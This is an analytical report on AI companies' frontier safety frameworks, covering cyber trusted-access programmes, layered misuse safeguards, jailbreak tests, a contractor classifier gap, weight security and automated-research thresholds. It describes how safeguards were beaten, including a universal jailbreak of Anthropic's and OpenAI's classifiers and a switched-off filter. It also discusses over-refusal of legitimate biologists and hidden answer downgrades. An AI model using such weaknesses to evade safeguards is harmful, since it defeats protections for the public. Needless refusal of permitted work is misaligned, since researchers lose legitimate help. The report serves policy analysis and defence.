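For Astra, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through the Daybreak Blue tier. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real with standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved attacking a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

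Daybreak Blue keeps some limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that were mostly outside the programme's purpose. OpenAI also still monitors members. In November, OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits set by the researcher, and invited security teams to apply through Daybreak.

The programmes work best if defenders fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Suppose a trusted company uses an AI model to find a serious flaw in a piece of software and tells the developer, who releases a fix within two weeks. If criminals get an equally capable model three months later, most users will have had time to install the fix. But if the software runs on factory machines that their owners update once a year, early access helps much less. It can also leave defenders with more known flaws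 than they can repair.

Vetting also creates new risks. In its analysis, OpenAI includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved work. A larger programme helps more defenders but gives thieves more accounts to target. Keeping it small is safer but probably favours large companies with established security teams over local hospitals or the volunteers who maintain free software.

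Users who have not been accepted into Daybreak face more restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. This is an inconvenience for most of these users, but for an independent researcher it may mean that the best model refuses to confirm a flaw they have already found.

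### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026, five months before Astra. It released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group, although its framework contained no cyber threshold.

The AI Security Institute's tests show why Mythos Preview caused concern. It was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. An early version finished it in three of ten attempts and a newer one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also beat a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

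OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts, matching the early version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally capable, and one test can't cover everything Anthropic considered. Still, the similar scores suggest that the models' hacking ability was not the only reason the two companies approached release differently.

Google took a third approach with Gemini 4 Argon, limiting its first release after it could not rule out that the model had reached a CCL. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyberdefence that would be "rolling out soon". The safety report Google published in October covers a separate assessment of the cyber CCL, tests of the safeguards against cyber misuse, and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

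Google chose to manage the risk by starting with a small group, which its framework does not require. The case also provides less evidence about cyber thresholds than Astra's does, because Google could not rule out the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons either, and that finding alone would have justified a cautious start.

### Did the rules or the companies' judgement decide?

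Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company acting on its own judgement, because Anthropic restricted the model although no written cyber rule required it to. This counts against the idea that companies act cautiously only when a threshold forces them to. The lack of a rule also meant that Anthropic could have released the model widely without breaking its framework, and that outsiders could not tell from the framework when the restriction should end.

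OpenAI had the most detailed rule of the three companies, yet it put its Critical model on general sale within days of the first release. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because Astra's public version refuses most of the dangerous work and defenders had had five more months to prepare since Mythos Preview. Still, it shows that a stricter written threshold need not lead to a more restricted release. OpenAI's framework requires the company to reduce the risk to a level that the company itself judges sufficient.

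The threshold still affected what OpenAI did internally. OpenAI added monitoring and restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical, and cited that finding as the reason. It might have made some of these changes anyway after the Hugging Face break-in, but because of the rule, it acted on a test result within a day, before Astra had caused any known harm.

The written rules had most influence on when OpenAI acted, while all three companies relied on judgement to decide who could use their models and on what terms. A more specific rule could cover part of that decision. For example, a company could promise to reserve its strongest cyber functions for vetted defenders until outside testers had failed for a stated period to get past the safeguards. It would still have to judge whether the testers were good enough, but it could no longer set the length of the delay after seeing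 how far ahead its competitors were.

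## Safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help

A company that finds a model dangerous usually still wants to release it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do so once they judge their deployment safeguards good enough, and Anthropic has promised to keep its safeguards running. The if-then rules therefore protect the public only if the safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help. Outside testers have attacked these safeguards since early 2025. The best ones are now much harder to beat than a model's own refusals, but skilled testers still beat them. The largest failure that any of the three companies has disclosed happened because Anthropic had left its classifiers switched off for a large group of users, not because of a clever attack.

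### What each framework requires

For models at CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic built those classifiers in early 2025 to block help with such weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, lists this promise among the commitments that apply whatever Anthropic's competitors do.

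This promise is easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, because it refers to a real system with published test results. But attackers have improved since early 2025, so a system that only matched the original could now stop fewer of them. Anthropic expects to exceed this minimum and says it should always be able to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

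At CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make it hard for even well-funded, well-staffed groups to reliably jailbreak its models. Anthropic's own commitment is weaker. It promises ASL-3-strength protections, which it could provide with classifiers that stop most amateurs but not the well-funded team of PhDs that CB-2 describes.

OpenAI doesn't commit to particular safeguards, and those listed in its appendix are only examples. For each way that harm could occur, its staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure them and set an "efficacy threshold" that each one should meet. Staff therefore have to state what would count as success, although OpenAI itself decides how high to set the threshold.

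One claim OpenAI can rely on is that monitors will catch dangerous users in time. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A hacker who attacks a hundred companies needs the model's help for days or weeks, so a ban halfway through protects the companies not yet attacked. But someone who has already copied instructions for making a virus can carry on after being banned.

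Google commits to a cycle of developing, testing and reviewing safeguards, but not to any particular safeguards. It says in its framework that they "may include" safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, bug bounties, and the detection and repair of jailbreaks. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers most of these, with separate sections on training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, and account enforcement after launch.

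### The layers a request meets

Any single safeguard can fail, so all three companies combine several kinds to stop their models from helping users do things like grow a dangerous virus. Anthropic set out its plan for this in October 2024.

The AI company first checks the user's account. Most people get the standard safeguards, while a few vetted users get looser ones. The company can also refuse service to people it has banned. These checks do little against someone using another person's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

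The next safeguard is training, in which developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests. It usually declines them, but not always. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for the first model that OpenAI treated as High for biology, reports that the model avoided unsafe answers 93.3% of the time on requests about violent wrongdoing and 82.6% on non-violent wrongdoing. These tests cover general harms, not biological weapons in particular. OpenAI also tests whether known jailbreaks get past the refusals, but those tests can't show how the model would respond to a new one.

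Classifiers screen both the request and the answer. Because they are separate from the main model, a trick that gets the main model to help may not work on them. Anthropic designed its output classifier to reassess the answer with every new token, so that it could stop an answer partway through without making users wait for a check of the whole text. The classifiers are called "Constitutional" because they are based on a written set of rules on which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic uses AI models to generate many examples from the rules, then trains the classifiers on them.

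Slower monitoring runs after the user has received an answer. It can use larger models than the live classifiers, since nobody is waiting, and it can look for patterns across many conversations. To limit the cost, Anthropic planned to have a cheap model scan the traffic and send anything suspicious to a more capable one. Anthropic explains in a description of its ASL-3 safeguards that it also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

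When staff discover a jailbreak, they retrain the classifiers on it and test the new version. If they can't do that immediately, they can change the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix. They can also ban the user's account. Staff learn about jailbreaks from monitoring, from their own attempts to break the system, and from bug bounties. OpenAI, for example, has offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology test questions.

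### When the layers fail together

Several layers of safeguards give much less protection if they fail on the same requests. In a hypothetical system with three layers (trained refusals, a classifier and later monitoring), each layer misses 10% of dangerous attempts.

If the failures are independent, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three layers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss exactly the same attempts, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

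Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of attempts, and 2% of attempts use a disguise that fools every layer. Each layer then misses about 8.2% of the other attempts. If those misses are independent, the disguised attempts get past all three layers, but almost none of the others do.

| How the layers fail | Share that gets past all three | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
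|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 10 |
| Together on 2% of attempts, otherwise independently | About 2.05% | About 205 |
| Always together | 10% | 1,000 |

Testing each layer separately would show the same 10% miss rate in all three cases. The company therefore has to test the whole system at once and look for shared causes of failure, such as classifiers trained on the same examples as the model's refusals, or one software setting that controls several safeguards.

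Someone who keeps trying is also more likely to get past the safeguards. If the layers fail independently and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a person has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the company bans them after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. So bans can add a lot of protection without making the classifiers more accurate, as long as the person can't easily open another account.

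### How well the classifiers have held up

Anthropic published its first results for Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. Staff attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by AI models. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks by people seeking a bounty, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

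Anthropic then tested the practical version in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get Claude to answer a forbidden question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at each of eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

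Most participants in the challenge lacked the skill or luck to beat the classifiers. But the challenge also showed that a safeguard can stop 95.6% of a fixed set of attacks and still be beaten within a week in a public contest, where attackers learn from each failure.

In January 2026, Anthropic described an improved system, Constitutional Classifiers++. A lightweight first stage checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context. This design used a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's baseline version, which ran the more demanding check on everything. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected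 model would.

The lower cost matters for security as well as profit, because it makes it easier for a company to run classifiers on all its models. A company that has to pay almost a quarter more for computing has a reason to limit them to the riskiest ones. The two systems' strength is harder to compare, since the 4.4% came from prepared attacks and the later result came from human attackers.

### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to fear?

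Anthropic designed its tests around universal jailbreaks because someone with little training would need help with many steps of a weapons project. A jailbreak that produced one dangerous answer and then stopped working would leave a novice stuck at the next step. This reasoning fits CB-1 well.

In his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argues that a group might face only one or a few bottlenecks, and that a single conversation could substantially change its prospects. Anthropic had suggested that one conversation was unlikely to help much, partly because its models show poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz answers that the group may need a particular fact or technique rather than a strategy.

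His objection is stronger for CB-2 than for CB-1. An experienced team can do most of the work itself and may know exactly which question to ask. A jailbreak that works once on one topic could help such a team more than a universal jailbreak would help a novice who can't follow the answers. A company that measures only universal jailbreaks could therefore get reassuring results while missing the failures that matter most for novel weapons.

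Companies also lack a shared way to compare jailbreaks. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing their severity, and has proposed its own for cyberattacks. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also describes how it grades severity, and separates two kinds of test. "Coverage" tests presumably check whether the safeguards apply to the right range of requests, and "adversarial robustness" tests check whether they withstand attacks. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For instance, it might block every openly dangerous question about toxins and still be easy to fool.

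### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading companies' safeguards by attacking them for about two years. Its red team has jailbroken every model it has tested, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. UK AISI also reports that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to beat. In its experience, overcoming a model's own refusals is much easier than developing attacks on the classifiers, so the classifiers provide most of the protection against skilled attackers.

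The same publication announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful method. UK AISI measured the attack by scoring how many specific technical details the models gave when asked harmful biology questions.

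| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with extra work on the prompts | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra work on the prompts | 94.3% |
| Cost of running the attack | About $330 | About $210 |

Before the attack, the average score against Anthropic's system was zero. The attack's low price is alarming, but it excludes most of the work involved. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also took hundreds of thousands of queries. The OpenAI accounts were exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that an ordinary account would have lost access after so many blocked requests.

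The result shows that the classifiers would not reliably stop a patient team with AI expertise, unless monitoring caught the team first. It doesn't show that a science graduate could beat them, and Anthropic built them mainly to stop less skilled people. The system that UK AISI defeated belongs to the same family that Anthropic's written policy uses as its minimum standard. A company could therefore keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as the original and still be open to an attack that nobody had invented when it set the standard.

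UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and each has since added defences against it. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because a classifier that examines one exchange at a time can't detect that somebody is testing it thousands of times. It recommends monitoring large batches of traffic for suspicious patterns and using several layers of defence.

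The companies give UK AISI more help than a criminal would get. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, direct access to classifier scores. Anthropic found that long cooperation uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests did. Because of this access, the testers' success rate is a poor estimate of an ordinary attacker's chances, but the access helps Anthropic find flaws before somebody else does.

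Anthropic also wants to depend less on outsiders. Its policy includes the goal that its internal red team should find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined. According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 Risk Report shows marginal progress on the wider group of goals that includes this one. He also concludes from the report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that the institute is anywhere near the limit of what attackers could do. If he is right, beating the bug bounties would be useful but is a fairly low bar, because the bounties are not the strongest test of Anthropic's safeguards.

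### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on one large group of users, the contractors who talk to its models and rate their answers. AI companies use these ratings in training. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its products in May 2025, but the blocking classifiers did not cover any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure in detail.

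About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate prepared answers. Outside vendors hired and vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the fairly unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. Anthropic says someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

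The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. The flag was a shared cause of failure for two of the three layers, the classifier and the later monitoring, so neither could reveal that the other was missing. The models' trained refusals were still in place, but they are easier to beat than the other two layers.

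After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

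Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports this, but it might have missed a person who disguised a dangerous project as ordinary research, because staff read 92 transcripts and relied on an AI model to find them among millions. Anthropic was also lucky in who its contractors were, since its own account of the vendors suggests that their screening would not have kept a dangerous person out.

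The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk in that report. It has since changed the February rating to low, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as "a quiet retroactive downgrade". The company also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

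A second failure on the same platforms supports that worry. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models for purposes outside their work. The route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain any model weights or customer data.

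These failures expose a weakness in how the companies write and test their promises. Anthropic's policy commits to a standard of protection but doesn't list every route people can use to reach a model. Its recommendations for the industry concern misuse through "product surfaces", and a platform for paid raters may not count as a product. The promise to "maintain or improve" protections also does little about a gap that was there from the start. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have the same problem, because for most models they require misuse safeguards only at external release, and they might treat contractors as internal users.

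Almost all the published testing would have missed the problem as well, because bounty hunters and government experts measure how hard it is to get past classifiers that are running. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak. A simple routine check might have caught the gap within days. Staff could regularly send a harmless request that the classifiers should block to every model, through every access route, and investigate any route that returned an answer.

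Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the details, since no law or outside investigator is known to have forced it to. It says it did so partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This could mean that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such gaps, haven't found them, or haven't disclosed them.

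### Real attempts at misuse

Safeguards matter partly because at least some people try to misuse the models for mass harm, as Anthropic's threat report from September 2026 shows. The report covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse, cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes the report's description of people who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

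The phrase "could support" a weapon is careful because the same work may also have a legitimate purpose, and a company that sees only the conversation often can't tell what the user intends. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, not a representative sample. They show that the threat exists, but not how common it is or how many attempts the company missed.

There is much more evidence on cyberattacks. A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets fit state espionage, used Claude in an operation against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and other European government bodies. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Anthropic said it blocked each malicious activity it identified (Associated Press, 2026). In these cases, however, the attackers had already done serious damage before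 Anthropic blocked them, so monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case someone illicitly collected a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says the stronger cyber safeguards on these models greatly reduce the harm they can do. That may be right, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse them, because they were newer and some were available only to selected users. The people who caused harm used the cheaper and less restricted Claude models. If a company puts its best defences only on its most powerful model, criminals can therefore still use its weaker models for a good deal of ordinary cybercrime.

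### Refused researchers and exemptions for biologists

Stronger classifiers also block people with good reasons for asking. Someone designing a vaccine may need to know how a virus enters a cell or why a mutation helps it spread, and an attacker might ask the same questions. Anthropic worsened this problem in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that restrict advanced biology in general, not just obvious weapons work. Mowshowitz calls them "draconian classifiers on everything biological".

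The average refusal rates that companies publish can hide how often safeguards block legitimate researchers. Suppose that one conversation in 100 concerns advanced biology, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 30% of those conversations and nothing else. Its refusal rate over all traffic is only 0.3%, but a biologist who starts ten such conversations can expect three to be blocked. A fair measure would report wrongful refusals separately for working biologists. None of the three frameworks limits how many harmless requests the safeguards may block. OpenAI's comes closest, by asking the company's Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

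Users at least need to know when a safeguard has affected their answer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. A hidden downgrade can be worse for a scientist than a refusal, because the scientist may rely on the weaker answer in an experiment instead of looking elsewhere.

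Companies can reduce the burden on legitimate users by loosening the classifiers or by exempting trusted users. Anthropic has done both. The Next Web reports that the company relaxed the biology safeguards on one public model during 2026. Before granting an exemption, Anthropic's staff check by hand whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's rules and how well it protects its information. The last check reduces the risk of stolen accounts. OpenAI announced a similar programme for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google gives vetted cybersecurity defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

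As in cybersecurity, vetting favours large, established organisations. Students and independent researchers who can't easily prove their security practices keep getting refusals.

Vetting also works better against some attackers than others. The science graduate in CB-1 probably doesn't belong to an organisation that would pass the checks. The CB-2 threshold concerns teams with recent PhDs and millions of dollars, and some of their members could work in the kind of laboratory that gets an exemption. Anthropic would learn little about one employee's intentions by checking the employer. It could reduce this risk by exempting only the topics that a project needs and by continuing to monitor the exempt accounts, which OpenAI already does for its vetted cyber defenders.

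## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without being subject to the company's classifiers and bans. Google warns in its framework that the thief may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model.

Theft is also harder to fix than a jailbreak, because the company can't take back stolen weights. If the thief posts them online, people who could never have broken into an AI company can download them.

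### RAND's five security levels

RAND published its scale in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at any level should also stop all weaker attackers. The budgets are RAND's rough figures for a single operation.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
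| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the weights are a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly an intelligence agency wants the weights. An agency that spies on hundreds of companies might give up on a well-defended one. But if its government is determined to get a particular model, the agency can spend years on the operation and recruit people inside the company.

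### What the three companies call for

| Company and threshold | Security for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | ASL-3 | Promised |
| Anthropic CB-2 | At least ASL-3 | Promised |
| Anthropic automated AI research | Security research projects and closer internal monitoring | Promised |
| OpenAI High | A list of security practices | Required |
| OpenAI Critical | Not specified; development halts until it is | Required |
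| Google CCLs for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation | Security Level 2+ | Recommended |
| Google CCL for faster AI research | SL3 | Recommended |
| Google CCL for fully automated AI research | SL4 | Recommended |

Anthropic's 2025 policy defined its ASL-3 security standard, which is distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3, by the attackers it should stop: activist hackers, criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to assign 5–10% of its workforce to security and related work to meet the standard.

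The controls make it difficult for any one person to copy the weights. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would replace permanent high-level access with temporary access. To get it, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights that set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. It called these plans non-binding, but in its current policy it promises to maintain or improve the protections it later built.

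OpenAI lists the security practices it requires but doesn't say how strong an attacker they should together withstand. For a model with High capability, it requires strict limits on access, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call at all hours, simulated attacks, and regular checks by outside auditors. An auditor can verify most of these fairly easily, but a company could follow the whole list and still be unable to stop a determined criminal group.

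Google's Security Level 2+ adds measures to RAND's SL2 that may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, a search of training data for tampering, and simulated attacks by skilled groups. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, so two companies could both aim for SL4 and build quite different defences.

Google recommends these levels to the whole industry but does not bind itself to them. It can accept weaker security for one of its own models if it judges that security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level. This could keep standards low, because two companies that both protect their models at SL2 could each point to the other as a reason not to improve. However, Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

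### Why Google stops at Security Level 2+

Google acknowledges that the theft of a model at its CBRN threshold could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it argues that the people who would gain the most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the weights as the organised crime groups RAND describes.

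The weakness in this argument is that the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal group might steal the weights to sell them or demand a ransom, and a state might steal them to save years of research. If either copy leaked, a science graduate with little money could use the model without breaking into anything. Security Level 2+ should offer some protection against the criminal group, but a state could probably still steal the weights.

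Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that reaches its cyberattack threshold. It still thinks the benefits of higher security don't justify the harm to innovation, because it expects defences to adapt after a theft. This is reasonable for a model that has just reached the threshold, but less convincing for a much more capable one, because the thief can start attacking at once while defenders need time to repair their systems. Google has only one cyber threshold, so it recommends the same security however far a model exceeds it.

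AI also makes RAND's attacker budgets a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do. The median cost of $168 in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that an attacker with $10,000 may soon be able to attempt operations that used to need a much larger team, though it doesn't show that a cheap attack would work against Google. A company that chose its security level based on attackers' budgets would then have to raise that level to stay as safe as before.

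### How Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined the term by access rather than skill, so a sophisticated insider is anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The only employees the standard still covered were therefore those without such access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

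Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The danger at its threshold for known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so those employees did not significantly affect the risk. The dangers from automated research, the other area where ASL-3 applied, generally came from models sabotaging work inside the company and did not require a theft.

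Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised the change after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He objected to a company lowering a requirement just before having to meet it. He also argued that the change might be large, because Anthropic had not said how many employees had the relevant access, and that outside criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. A standard meant to stop organised crime would therefore be difficult to meet without also guarding against misuse of trusted accounts.

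Anthropic's weakest reason is the small number of employees with access. A small number makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the damage from one. Suppose 200 employees could get access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2% a year. If the thief published the weights, the large number of users that worried Anthropic would have the model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak may still have been the more likely danger in 2025, since outside testers had found one within a week in Anthropic's public challenge. That is a reason to work on jailbreaks first, but it doesn't show that theft by insiders was unimportant.

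The timing of the change also counts against Anthropic. Its report on activating ASL-3 shows that tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, had suggested that future models would soon approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic therefore knew that it might soon have to meet the standard. Under the 2025 policy, if it could not do so or find an equivalent temporary measure, it had to delete the model's weights and pause training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" on its website and has not said whether it would have met the earlier version of the standard.

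The change may have affected Anthropic's security less than its promise. Time-limited access and approval by a colleague make theft harder for trusted engineers too, whether or not the standard requires the company to stop them. But an employee who thought those controls were too weak could no longer say that Anthropic was failing to meet the standard.

### The gap between Anthropic's advice and its promises

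Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included both what the company thinks every leading developer should do at each threshold and what it promises to do itself. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the overall risk also depends on its competitors.

At CB-1, Anthropic advises developers to take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and outside applications, and expects to follow this advice itself. At CB-2, it advises security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

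This difference matters because the attackers that CB-2 describes, teams with millions of dollars, might not be able to hack Anthropic but could offer an engineer a very large bribe. SL4 should be able to stop an engineer who accepts, but the ASL-3 standard, as Anthropic narrowed it in 2025, doesn't have to. The difference could soon affect a real model, because Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2.

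Anthropic adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Two rival developers would not need to protect their weights from each other if reliable outside rules bound them both. No such regime currently covers every capable state and company, so this qualification does little to lower the recommended level.

### The November 2026 finding on automated research

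Anthropic's strongest advice on preventing theft applies at its threshold for automated AI research. Although this is not a misuse threshold, a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model that automates AI research to build more capable models, including ones that can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for recommending security levels SL3 and SL4 at its own AI research thresholds.

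Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration was likely. Doubling means that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would produce an 81-fold gain.

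In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

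On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the research is going rather than about a single model.

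Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that no user or thief, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security. It says the controls on malicious insiders should apply even to the chief executive, whereas those in ASL-3 don't cover the employees with the most access.

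Anthropic's promises for itself are mostly about research and monitoring. It will fund ambitious projects to find new ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and it had launched the first ones by April 2026. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The plan also covers jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined.

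According to GovAI, Anthropic promises at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its protections. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments", and it may change them. The policy sets no date for reaching SL4.

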